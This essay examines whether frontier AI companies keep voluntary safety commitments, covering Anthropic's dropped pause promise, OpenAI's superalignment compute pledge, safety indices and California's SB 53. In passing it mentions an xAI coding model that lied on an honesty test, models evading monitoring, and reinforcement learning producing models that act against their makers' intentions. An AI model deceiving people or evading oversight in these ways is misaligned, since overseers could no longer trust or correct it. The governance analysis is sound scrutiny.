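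Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team shortly before Coxon resigned, but stayed in the field. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Benton writes that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety, and announces a move to METR, an independent organization that evaluates the safety of the companies' systems. An evaluator there has no vote in a company's internal arguments and, unless the company grants generous access, lacks much of the information that employees have. But the company can't overrule the evaluator's findings to meet a launch date.

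## The companies' defence that restraint must bind everyone

Benton thinks competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety. The companies cite the same competition to explain why they keep building. They argue that if one developer stops alone, its rivals will carry on and the lead will pass to people who may be less careful. By this argument, a company does not contradict itself by asking for a rule that slows everyone and racing until there is one.

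Someone who fishes in an overfished lake can take the same position. They may want a limit on everyone's catch but keep fishing until one is set, because holding back alone would save hardly any fish. Few people would call them a hypocrite if they respected the limit once it was set. The comparison is a little generous to AI companies, because one boat makes little difference to a lake, while there are only a handful of frontier developers and each developer's new model gives the others a reason to hurry.

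In his September essay, Amodei divides his plan by who has to take part. Anthropic would admit outside evaluators regardless of what its rivals did. Limits on the rate of progress would need other companies to join, and he warns that some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports a similar argument from OpenAI, that shared rules are needed so that cautious companies don't fall behind.

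AI companies can sometimes slow down alone. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". Heath had already reported a pause in August, so there may have been two. Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks in November, also without waiting for a rule. The companies' argument therefore has to be that they can't stop alone for long enough to matter. Yet Anthropic once promised to stop for as long as it took to put its safeguards in place.

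### What Anthropic promised about pausing

The 2023 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, with stricter levels for more capable models. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes the policy's central promise, to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever Anthropic's ability to build them exceeded its ability to put the matching safeguards in place. For example, if its next model required protection against a kind of theft that Anthropic couldn't yet prevent, the company would have to wait.

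*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI, traces how the exception to Anthropic's promise to pause grew. In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic said it would then press the US government to regulate. Because the exception was in a footnote, someone who read only the main text could easily have thought the promise was unconditional.

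### What version 3.0 changed

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic published version 3.0, which dropped the promise to pause. The company also moved some of its most demanding safeguards, such as protecting a model's weights from theft by hostile states, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it will work toward the recommendations but doesn't promise to meet them alone. It kept the safeguards it already had, including filters against misuse for chemical and biological weapons, and promised to maintain them whatever its rivals do.

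Anthropic replaced the old promise with two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals that the company will grade itself on, though it doesn't count them as hard commitments. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, assesses the overall danger from Anthropic's models, including some it uses only internally. Anthropic also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective and cost about the same.

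Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. It had hoped that its tests would show clearly when a model became dangerous, but they didn't. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the matter, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Governments had also acted more slowly than Anthropic hoped. Some safeguards at the higher levels might also be impossible for one company to implement alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research organization RAND, which found that stopping the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

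Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, adds that the old policy distorted the company's judgment. Gallagher quotes him in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* as saying that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". If testers found that a model had crossed a threshold, the company might have to stop, so everyone had a reason to hope the model hadn't. Karnofsky doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable calls under this pressure.

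That is a good reason to change the policy, but an awkward one for Anthropic to give, because it means the people judging the danger had a strong motive to underestimate it. Version 3.0 weakens that motive but doesn't remove it, since investors and customers still want the next model.

Karnofsky also thinks a company rarely knows enough to choose a good binding commitment years in advance. He doesn't rule out pausing alone, but argues that doing so in today's political climate would make Anthropic look alarmist and help its competitors raise money. He believes a proposal for mutual restraint is more credible from a company that could win the race.

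Anthropic has revised the policy three times since. In April 2026 it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, which it said had always been true. Later that month it let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, request outside reviews of Risk Reports. In May it revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. None of these changes restored the promise to pause, because the first allows Anthropic to pause but does not require it to, and the other two deal with other matters.

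In November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. This condition doesn't depend on what rivals do, so he evidently accepts that some dangers would justify stopping alone. But he gave no test for it, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it had been met.

### What staff had told people

Many of the critics don't think Anthropic should have kept the old policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI safety takes place, calls the policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to drop it, but he objects to how employees had described it. According to Mowshowitz, Habryka says employees told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company to a mast, like Odysseus, whose crew tied him up so that he couldn't steer toward the Sirens. Some told him Anthropic was ready to pause if it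 couldn't withstand state-backed hackers.

A written exchange from 2023 partly supports him. When a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic evidently hadn't read the policy. Hubinger now says he was describing what the conditions were, not promising that they would never change.

Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, agrees that this exchange is a poor example but accepts the broader criticism. Thomas writes that many staff, and much of the original text, presented "a much more ironclad view of these commitments" than version 3.0 reflects, and that this showed poor judgment. Thomas also says the policy played some role in recruitment. Thomas's concession matters because Habryka's evidence comes mostly from private conversations, which outsiders can't check.

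For some critics this was the second such disappointment. Ruben Bloom recalls employees telling him in 2022 that Anthropic was committed to not pushing the frontier of AI. After the company dropped that commitment, its policy on pausing became the new reason to trust it.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favorably. They think Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind. They had never thought this was likely. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have given it a reason to claim that its own contribution to the danger was small even if it wasn't. Or it could have dropped the promise openly and explained why, which is the option they prefer.

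They still see a loss, because a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic considered the danger serious, and might have moved governments to act. A report that calls the danger unacceptable but justifies releasing the model anyway wouldn't have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will weaken their promises without publishing anything comparable to Risk Reports.

### Hypocrisy, a broken promise or a change of mind

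The announcement itself is hard to call hypocritical, because Anthropic said publicly that the promise no longer held instead of professing to keep it while quietly ignoring it. It also did so before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its word.

Whether Anthropic broke a promise depends on what people had been told about the policy. Anthropic had always said that it might revise the policy, so readers of the text had something close to what Pettit calls an avowal, which leaves room for a change of mind. Someone who took a job there after hearing that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to change course had been given something closer to a pledge.

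Anthropic's reasons were partly new. It seems to have learned from experience that its tests gave unclear results. But it can't have been surprised that rivals might race ahead with weaker safeguards, because it had written an exception for that case in 2024.

The stronger case for hypocrisy concerns the period before the announcement. Thomas says that staff could read early discussions of something like version 3.0 in January 2025, thirteen months before it appeared. If Anthropic's leaders already knew by then that they wouldn't pause, they let the public rely on a commitment they no longer had. Those discussions don't show that the leaders had decided on the change, though, and Mowshowitz has confirmed that the board approved the new version only shortly before its release. Records of what the leaders believed in 2025 would settle this better than comparing the two texts.

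On the commitment account of hypocrisy, it also matters whether the company accepted blame. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that he didn't think the company was making "any kind of U-turn". Thomas was more willing to accept blame than Kaplan, though Kaplan has much more authority to accept it for the company.

### Two companies' clauses about rivals

OpenAI has a similar exception in its own safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, which it revised in April 2025.

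| | When the company may relax its safeguards | What it says it will do then |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Say so publicly, avoid adding meaningfully to the overall danger, and stay more protective than the rival |
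| Anthropic, February 2026 | It needs no exception for the strictest safeguards, which are now recommendations | Explain the decision to go ahead in a Risk Report |

OpenAI's condition is easier to check than Anthropic's 2024 version. Everyone can see a release, but only a rival's staff may know that the rival is about to pass a threshold. OpenAI also promised to remain more careful than the rival, though it didn't say by how much.

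Both exceptions let a company relax its safeguards if doing so adds little to the danger its rivals have already created. If several companies follow that rule, each can weaken its safeguards slightly after the others do, and together they can end up with far weaker safeguards than they started with, even though every step looked harmless. Version 3.0 avoids this reasoning only by not promising the strictest safeguards in the first place.

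### A limit for the whole industry

In late November 2026, Pachocki proposed that companies could set shared limits using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. If a model gave every word that actually came next a probability of one in eight, its perplexity would be 8. A better model gives those words higher probabilities, so its score is lower. Companies could agree not to go below a certain score until they were better at understanding and monitoring their models.

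Pachocki also published OpenAI's own scores. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes him admitting that this gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". Because publishing the scores puts OpenAI at a disadvantage, it is better evidence of good faith than an essay would be.

On 30 November, Altman and Brockman built on the proposal. They want the limits to loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and companies to show that they have enough safeguards before passing each one. They would base the first limit on whether people can still monitor what models do. They also wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control over the future. But as Constantin points out, they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company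 that didn't.

Anthropic answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but he doesn't think a limit can be based on this measure alone. The measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which rewards teach a model to do things such as write code and solve science problems.

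According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the article, Kaplan compares four older OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 were almost equally good at predicting text, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on how well models predict text would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

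Kaplan also objects that a company could, at almost no cost, change its training so that the number looks worse while the model stays just as capable. He adds that if a limit applied only to the first stage, companies would put more effort into the second, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against their makers' intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of simulated tasks for reinforcement learning and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall ability, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

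These are good objections to the measure, and OpenAI had itself suggested combining it with others. Still, the two companies are now debating how to measure a limit before anyone has said what the limit should be. That order is sensible for scientists, but it also means OpenAI can support a limit without knowing, or revealing, whether its next model would be allowed.

### Would they keep the rule they ask for?

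A company that races while asking for a rule that binds everyone has a stronger defence against the charge of hypocrisy if it said in advance that its restraint depended on others, works to get the rule adopted, and would obey it.

Anthropic now relies on a different condition from the one it stated in advance. Its 2024 exception applied when a rival reached a dangerous level first. Under version 3.0, as Mowshowitz stresses, Anthropic may itself get there first. The difference is significant because he considers Anthropic arguably in the lead, and a company that gets there first can't say it is only responding to danger that somebody else has already created. OpenAI's exception has stayed closer to what its argument requires.

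Anthropic's efforts to secure a binding rule have become more convincing over the year. In March, Williams and Freund argued that if only regulation can solve the problem, as Anthropic says, the company should be pushing harder for it. Since then Amodei has proposed legislation with speed limits, and Anthropic has given a second large gift to a group that favors regulation. Amodei has also changed his mind about timing. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

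OpenAI's record is more mixed. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) says the company is pushing for mandatory national safety requirements and will support state laws until Congress acts. But Fortune (2026) reports that critics of OpenAI's policy ideas point to the role of its executives, including Lehane, in Leading the Future.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and observes that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when he called for a slower one. A limit that arrives while Anthropic is ahead could preserve its lead. This doesn't make the limit a bad idea, but a company's support for rules is more impressive if it also accepts rules somebody else designed.

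It is hardest to know whether the companies would comply, because the rule doesn't exist yet, but how they treat existing rules is some guide. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, California's law on safety frameworks. Gallagher, writing about the findings of a watchdog group called the Midas Project, reports that shortly before the law took effect, the company published a separate and much thinner document to satisfy it, so its more detailed policy remained voluntary. This is legal, and a cautious lawyer might have advised it, but it isn't what one would expect from a company eager to be bound.

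OpenAI has read its own framework narrowly. In February 2026 it rated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as highly capable in cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that this rating should have triggered safeguards against the model pursuing its own aims. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, an ability it says it has no robust way to test. Nobody outside the company had the authority to settle the dispute before the release. A company that reads its own rules narrowly will probably read a law narrowly too, unless someone else decides what the law means.

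### When a promise costs too much

Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted much of this in July 2024. Gallagher quotes their claim that policies like Anthropic's "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They blamed financial pressure rather than insincerity. Frontier AI is so expensive that companies depend on investors and suppliers of computing power, who won't tolerate promises that threaten their returns. Even a company founded for safety therefore has to behave like one that maximizes profit. One of their examples is OpenAI's board, which dismissed Altman in 2023 but had to take him back within days, after Microsoft offered jobs to him and his staff.

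This objection is more serious than the charge of insincerity, because it applies even if the companies are telling the truth about their motives. It also casts doubt on their support for a rule. Hermle and Leicht expect a company's policy staff to avoid proposing anything that would seriously hurt its business.

The best reply accepts part of the objection. If promises collapse because rivals don't share the burden, then a law that puts the same burden on everyone should remove much of the pressure, and the companies say they want such a law. It also seems too strong to say that promises collapse "easily". Anthropic says it developed increasingly accurate filters against chemical and biological misuse to comply with its policy, and it has kept them. In November it delayed its next model by six weeks, though no policy required it to. Mowshowitz had promised in April to admit he was wrong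 if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. Six weeks may be too short to count, but under Hermle and Leicht's theory one would expect less from a company that had just sold shares to the public.

However, a rule for everyone would protect companies only from losing ground to competitors. If the whole industry slowed down, no rival would overtake Anthropic, but Anthropic would still have to pay for the computing power it has agreed to buy, and its investors might oppose the rule for that reason alone. The companies' argument explains why they don't want to stop alone, but it doesn't show that they would be willing to stop together. The clearest sign of that willingness would be their support for a specific bill that would reduce their own revenue even if every competitor obeyed it.

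## Whether AI companies' promises lead to action or stand in for it

AI companies have made many safety promises that no law required, and their record of keeping them gives some indication of how they would treat a shared rule. The record is also relevant to whether promising something tends to make an organization less likely to do it, as Brunsson thinks, or more likely, as defenders of aspirational talk think. Both sides expect organizations to fall short of what they say, so a count of broken promises can show how large the gap is but not which side is right.

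### What the companies promised the White House

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, for example, to have experts test their models for dangerous abilities, protect model weights from theft and reward outsiders who report weaknesses. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

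*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments, using what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed in 76% of cases, and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the commitments. For instance, it is hard to say what a company must do to "protect children".

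The companies averaged 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, although Apple had only five months to act and the others had at least fifteen. The companies showed the least evidence of protecting model weights, averaging 17% according to the paper's abstract and 22.9% according to its results section. The figures differ because the paper lists the data company Palantir among those with no points but gives it full marks in its table.

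A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence from the company, but a company can do a great deal without publicizing it. A developer that keeps its weights on isolated computers, screens the few employees who can reach them and tells nobody would score zero for security. Keeping quiet wouldn't break its word, because only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. It may also have good reason to keep quiet, since describing its defenses could help thieves.

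The scores can also be too high. Wang and colleagues relied on the companies' own documents and left out leaks and news reports, so a company could earn a point by describing a practice well. They also gave credit for a constructive step even if the company did something else that undermined it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The true figure could therefore be higher or lower than 53%.

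The differences in scores between commitments are more informative than the average score. Each company signed all eight commitments at once, so signing can't be the reason it kept some and neglected others. Every company reported what its models can do, which also helps to sell them. OpenAI had the highest overall score, but only Google and Inflection showed that they give their trust and safety teams real resources or authority.

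### How a panel of experts graded the companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies on more than their promises. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence up to 3 June 2026, partly through a survey that five of the companies answered. It arranged the evidence under 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew best, weighting each indicator as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades.

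Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. Grades were lowest, with none above a D+, for what the institute calls existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities.

The institute concluded that reassuring statements by the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI don't match how their companies behave commercially or respond to proposed laws. It also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models came close to specified danger limits.

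The institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor disclosure from poor practice, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. It also isn't neutral, since the Future of Life Institute launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in early 2026. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of the panel's members share the institute's worries about advanced AI. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company answered the institute's survey. Another is whether the company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, so a company can lose marks for disagreeing with the institute about policy.

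Mistral told Axios that the index penalizes companies that publish their models' weights, even though their customers can add whatever safety controls they need. That objection has some merit for the lowest grades, but it doesn't explain the grades of the top companies, which mostly keep their weights private and still got no better than a C+ from reviewers who had read their policies closely.

### Who published a safety framework

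A promise to publish something is easier to check. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. In December 2025, METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, included frameworks from 12 of the 20. IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The other six, 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu, had published no framework.

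According to the Future of Life Institute's index, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still lacked a full framework in June 2026. The index doesn't cover the other six companies, and some of them may have published one after December. So between two and eight signatories lacked a full framework in June.

Some frameworks leave out part of what the companies promised. According to Zhang and colleagues, the signatories agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below their own limits. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the 12 frameworks and for halting development in eight.

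It is even harder to find out whether companies follow what they published. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria and found many commitments too vague for anyone to tell whether the company had kept them.

xAI wrote one commitment that was precise, and then released a model that appeared to break it. Its framework of August 2025 barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a particular honesty test. A week later, Gallagher reports, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time. The company said the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding. That autumn it told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had put most of its framework into practice.

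### Why the size of the gap decides little

None of these figures shows what the companies would have done without their promises. Suppose 50 of 100 companies would protect their model weights well without any pledge, and all 100 then pledge to do so. The table shows three possible outcomes.

| Would act without a pledge | Act after signing | Break the pledge | Effect of the pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
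| 50 | 30 | 70 | 20 fewer companies act (counter-coupling) |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | None (decoupling) |
| 50 | 70 | 30 | 20 more companies act (a real effect) |

Every row includes many broken promises. In the last row, 30 companies break their word, but the pledge has still worked because 20 companies now protect their weights that otherwise wouldn't have. Half the companies in the middle row keep their word, but they would have acted the same way without the pledge.

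The average of 53% that Wang and colleagues found fits all three rows. Making the commitments did harm if the same companies would have scored 70% without them, and did good if they would have scored 35%. They didn't try to measure the effect of the commitments, but they recommend that companies report what they changed because of a commitment, which would help if the companies reported honestly.

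Comparing companies that signed a pledge with companies that didn't can mislead, because careful companies may be readier to sign. Suppose there are 100 careful companies and 100 careless ones, and that 70 of the careful ones and 30 of the careless ones would protect their model weights whether or not they signed. If only the careful companies sign, 70% of signatories protect their weights and only 30% of the others do, so the pledge looks effective even though it changed nothing. The comparison could even hide harm, since signatories would still be ahead by 60% to 30% if signing led ten of the careful companies to stop protecting their weights.

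Something like this probably happened with the White House commitments. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69% on average, and the eight that signed in September scored 44.6%. Both groups had more than 15 months before Wang and colleagues scored them, so the first group's two extra months can't explain much of the gap. The researchers suspect that the early signatories' practices were already closer to the commitments.

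A better test compares a company's own conduct before and after a promise. By this test, the Seoul promise seems to have had some effect. METR counted three frameworks in August 2024 and twelve by December 2025, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), companies announced more than half of the twelve in 2025. xAI published a draft made up largely of placeholders in February 2025, when its deadline under the Seoul promise fell, and took six more months to publish a fuller version. This is especially suggestive, because a company that had been planning a framework anyway would be unlikely to publish placeholders.

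Over the same period, Europe and California were also preparing rules that would require frameworks, and companies knew this. Still, the promise probably led some companies to publish sooner than they would have otherwise. That may not have made anyone safer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the effectiveness of the frameworks as uncertain, partly because outsiders have rarely been able to assess whether companies comply.

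Anthropic's recent history looks more like counter-coupling. The Future of Life Institute observes that the company's warnings have sharpened while its commitments have weakened. In 2026 Amodei put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at roughly 25%, and that February Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Brunsson's theory would explain both changes if the warnings had earned the company enough goodwill to drop the promise. But both could instead have come from more capable models, which would make Amodei more worried and a pause more expensive.

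### Telling four explanations apart

No one can observe what AI companies would have done without the promises they made in 2023, so the best remaining evidence is in the details of particular cases. There are four main explanations for why a company hasn't done what it promised.

Compensation is Brunsson's counter-coupling, in which the promise itself relieves the pressure to act. Muddling through means nobody settles who has to do what. Crilly and colleagues found it at companies whose managers disagreed about their duties. Aspiration means the company can't yet do what it said but is working toward it. Deception means the people who made the promise never intended to keep it.

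| | Timing | Resources | Response to exposure | Private belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation | The promise comes when pressure is high, and effort fades as pressure falls | Enough for a visible sign of effort | A new promise or a reorganization | Leaders may be sincere |
| Muddling through | Delays are irregular and get worse when the company is in turmoil | Uneven, with no agreed budget or person in charge | Surprise, then an attempt to sort out who is responsible | People are sincere but understand the promise differently |
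| Aspiration | Action comes late but increases | They grow from year to year | An admission, with a new date and a plan | Leaders expect to get there |
| Deception | No preparation, even at the start | Only what the appearance requires | Denial, or pressure on those who know | Leaders knew they wouldn't deliver |

A company can fit more than one row. Deception often involves compensation, since leaders who lie about their plans may also relieve the pressure on themselves. Compensation can also happen without deception, as when executives sincerely promise to fund a safety team, notice that the criticism has stopped, and give the money to something more urgent.

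How a company allocates its resources is usually the best evidence of whether its promises lead to action. Budgets leave records, and spending more on safety means spending less on something else, so a company can't easily fake this commitment for long. But one needs several years of figures to learn much, because a team that gets 2% of the budget in its first year might be a token effort or the beginning of a larger one.

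A company's response to exposure is easier to observe but harder to interpret. In February 2026, Google released an improved version of a reasoning mode for Gemini that scored more than twice as high on one test as the model Google said it ran on. Gallagher's organization asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations, as Google's framework seemed to require. A spokesperson replied that the evaluations of the older model still applied, and later added that Google had done more tests. A week after the release, Google announced a new model, which suggests that the improved mode had been running on it. The spokesperson may have been trying to conceal this in the first answer, or may not have known.

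Only evidence of private beliefs can establish deception, and outsiders seldom get that evidence. They can still check which explanations the other evidence rules out.

### OpenAI's 20% promise

In July 2023, the month of the first White House commitments, OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to try to work out how to control superintelligence. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI wrote that it had no way to stop a superintelligent system from going rogue. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", where compute means computing power, mostly in the form of specialized chips.

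Less than a year later, OpenAI closed the team. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, spoke to six people familiar with the team's work, who all said it had never received close to 20%. Researchers could ask for more computing power than OpenAI's quarterly budgets gave them, but senior managers routinely turned this team down. According to Tech Brew, *The New Yorker* reported in April 2026 that the team's share was about 1 to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

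Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares, and OpenAI didn't answer his questions. Leike publicly supported their account when he resigned in May 2024, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

How badly OpenAI broke the promise depends on what the promise meant. One source told Kahn that nobody had ever explained how to calculate the 20%. OpenAI could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1 to 2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth. Under the last reading, a team that got 1 to 2% in its first year was on schedule. But OpenAI closed the team before the large share was due, so even under this generous reading, it kept the promise only if it spent the computing power on the same kind of research elsewhere.

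OpenAI said it had moved the researchers into its wider research organization instead of keeping them separate, Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*. Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and wrote that OpenAI needed to "keep elevating our safety work". They wanted to focus more on testing models under development and less on theories about how to make future models safe.

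Merging safety work with production could have brought OpenAI's safety researchers closer to real decisions, since a separate team makes it easier for an organization to keep safety from interfering with production. But by August 2024 about half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left, according to Fortune (2024). The magazine also reported that staff had only nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in the same month that it closed the team.

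Muddling through explains why nobody defined the 20%, but it doesn't explain the refusals very well. Kahn's sources said Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team when its requests had been refused, and that other executives, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, helped make the decisions. The people who controlled the chips therefore knew the team wanted more.

Turmoil at the company seems to have made the shortage worse. Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023 and never returned to work after Altman was reinstated. Five sources said the problems grew after this, and sources explained that nobody else on the team had enough standing to argue for its share. Another source said the team had been short of computing power from the beginning. Both accounts could be true, but if the shortage began in July rather than November, it looks less like the result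 of a power struggle and more like a failure to plan for the figure OpenAI had announced.

If the promise had been an aspiration, the team's share should have grown, but there is no sign that it did. The promise did give critics something to use, as Fairfax would expect. Without the 20% figure, Leike's complaint would have been an ordinary budget dispute, and Kahn would have had no broken promise to report. This pressure evidently wasn't enough to save the team.

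The compensation explanation fits OpenAI's response well, since the company answered the criticism with a statement about safety and a reorganization. But the explanation also requires that the promise relieved pressure on OpenAI. The promise can't have reassured the company's own safety researchers for long, because at least six from other teams left within a few months of Leike and Sutskever. It may have reassured legislators and journalists, who couldn't see the budget, but nobody has shown that it did.

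The evidence for deception is weaker. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) describes memos by OpenAI staff, including Sutskever and Amodei, that *The New Yorker*'s reporters called "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Both men later founded rival companies, and Amodei had left OpenAI before it made this promise. OpenAI also made departing employees sign agreements that let it take back their shares if they criticized the company, which would have helped hide a broken promise. However, the agreements weren't specific to this team, and Altman said that he hadn't known about the provision and that OpenAI had never enforced it.

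OpenAI's leaders may have changed their minds about which safety research was worth funding. In the *New Yorker* article, according to Tech Brew, Altman said that much of traditional AI-safety work doesn't suit his "vibes". OpenAI also did roughly what he and Brockman had said it would do. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's panel ranked the company first for risk assessment, which largely concerns testing current models, but gave it a D+ for existential safety, which is closer to the old team's subject. Changing their minds would be more excusable than lying, but it wouldn't be a sufficient excuse if OpenAI had made what Pettit calls a pledge.

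The public evidence best supports a mixture of these explanations. OpenAI made a promise too vague to enforce, and its executives then repeatedly preferred other uses for the chips. A budget from the summer of 2023 would show whether they ever planned to keep the promise. If the budget set aside a growing share that managers later cut, OpenAI broke a promise it had meant to keep. If the share never went above 1 or 2%, somebody approved a public figure that the company had no plan to reach.

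Even that budget would show only how far OpenAI fell short of the 20% it promised, not whether the promise did any good. Without the promise, OpenAI might have given the team the same 1 to 2%, or less, or never have set up the team.

OpenAI has until July 2027 to keep its four-year promise to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023 to research on controlling superintelligence. The company has far more computing power now, so the promised amount would be a much smaller share of what it uses today. It may already be using that much for safety research, especially since it moved resources to safety in August 2026. To show that it had kept its promise, OpenAI would have to publish how much computing power it had secured by July 2023 and how much its research on controlling superintelligence has used since.

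## Whether law, audits and public exposure close the gap

No law requires OpenAI to publish the figures that would show whether it is keeping its 20% promise. But since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to follow the safety policies they publish. The European Union can now fine developers that neglect serious risks, and six American companies have agreed to hire outside auditors.

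Research on other organizations suggests that such scrutiny could have very different effects. It may turn symbolic policies into practice, as seems to have happened when American companies had to start reporting their share buybacks. It may produce means-ends decoupling, in which a company runs every test it promised but the tests do little to reduce the danger. Or it may lead companies to promise less so that they have fewer promises to be caught breaking.

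If outside pressure made an AI company keep its promises, the company would delay launches until safety tests were done. If the pressure led to means-ends decoupling, the company would publish longer safety reports but have just as many dangerous incidents. If it led the company to promise less, the company would publish shorter or vaguer frameworks. A company could also respond in several of these ways at once.

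### What the rules require

California's SB 53 lets AI developers write their own safety rules and makes those rules binding. According to Fortune (2026), AI companies with annual revenue of $500 million or more must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and they may not mislead people about whether they follow it. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is about eight minutes of revenue for Anthropic at the third-quarter rate Mowshowitz reported.

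Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. The changes, listed in a California State Assembly analysis, included cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million and exempting false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The changes also let companies withhold from the public their risk assessments of models they use internally. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives summaries of these assessments but must keep them confidential.

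The law may counter policy-practice decoupling best by protecting staff, who know whether a test took place. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) explains that employees who assess or manage risks can report violations and serious public dangers. If they allege retaliation, their employer has to disprove it. This protection helps less with means-ends decoupling, because a tester who runs a useless test exactly as the framework describes has no violation to report.

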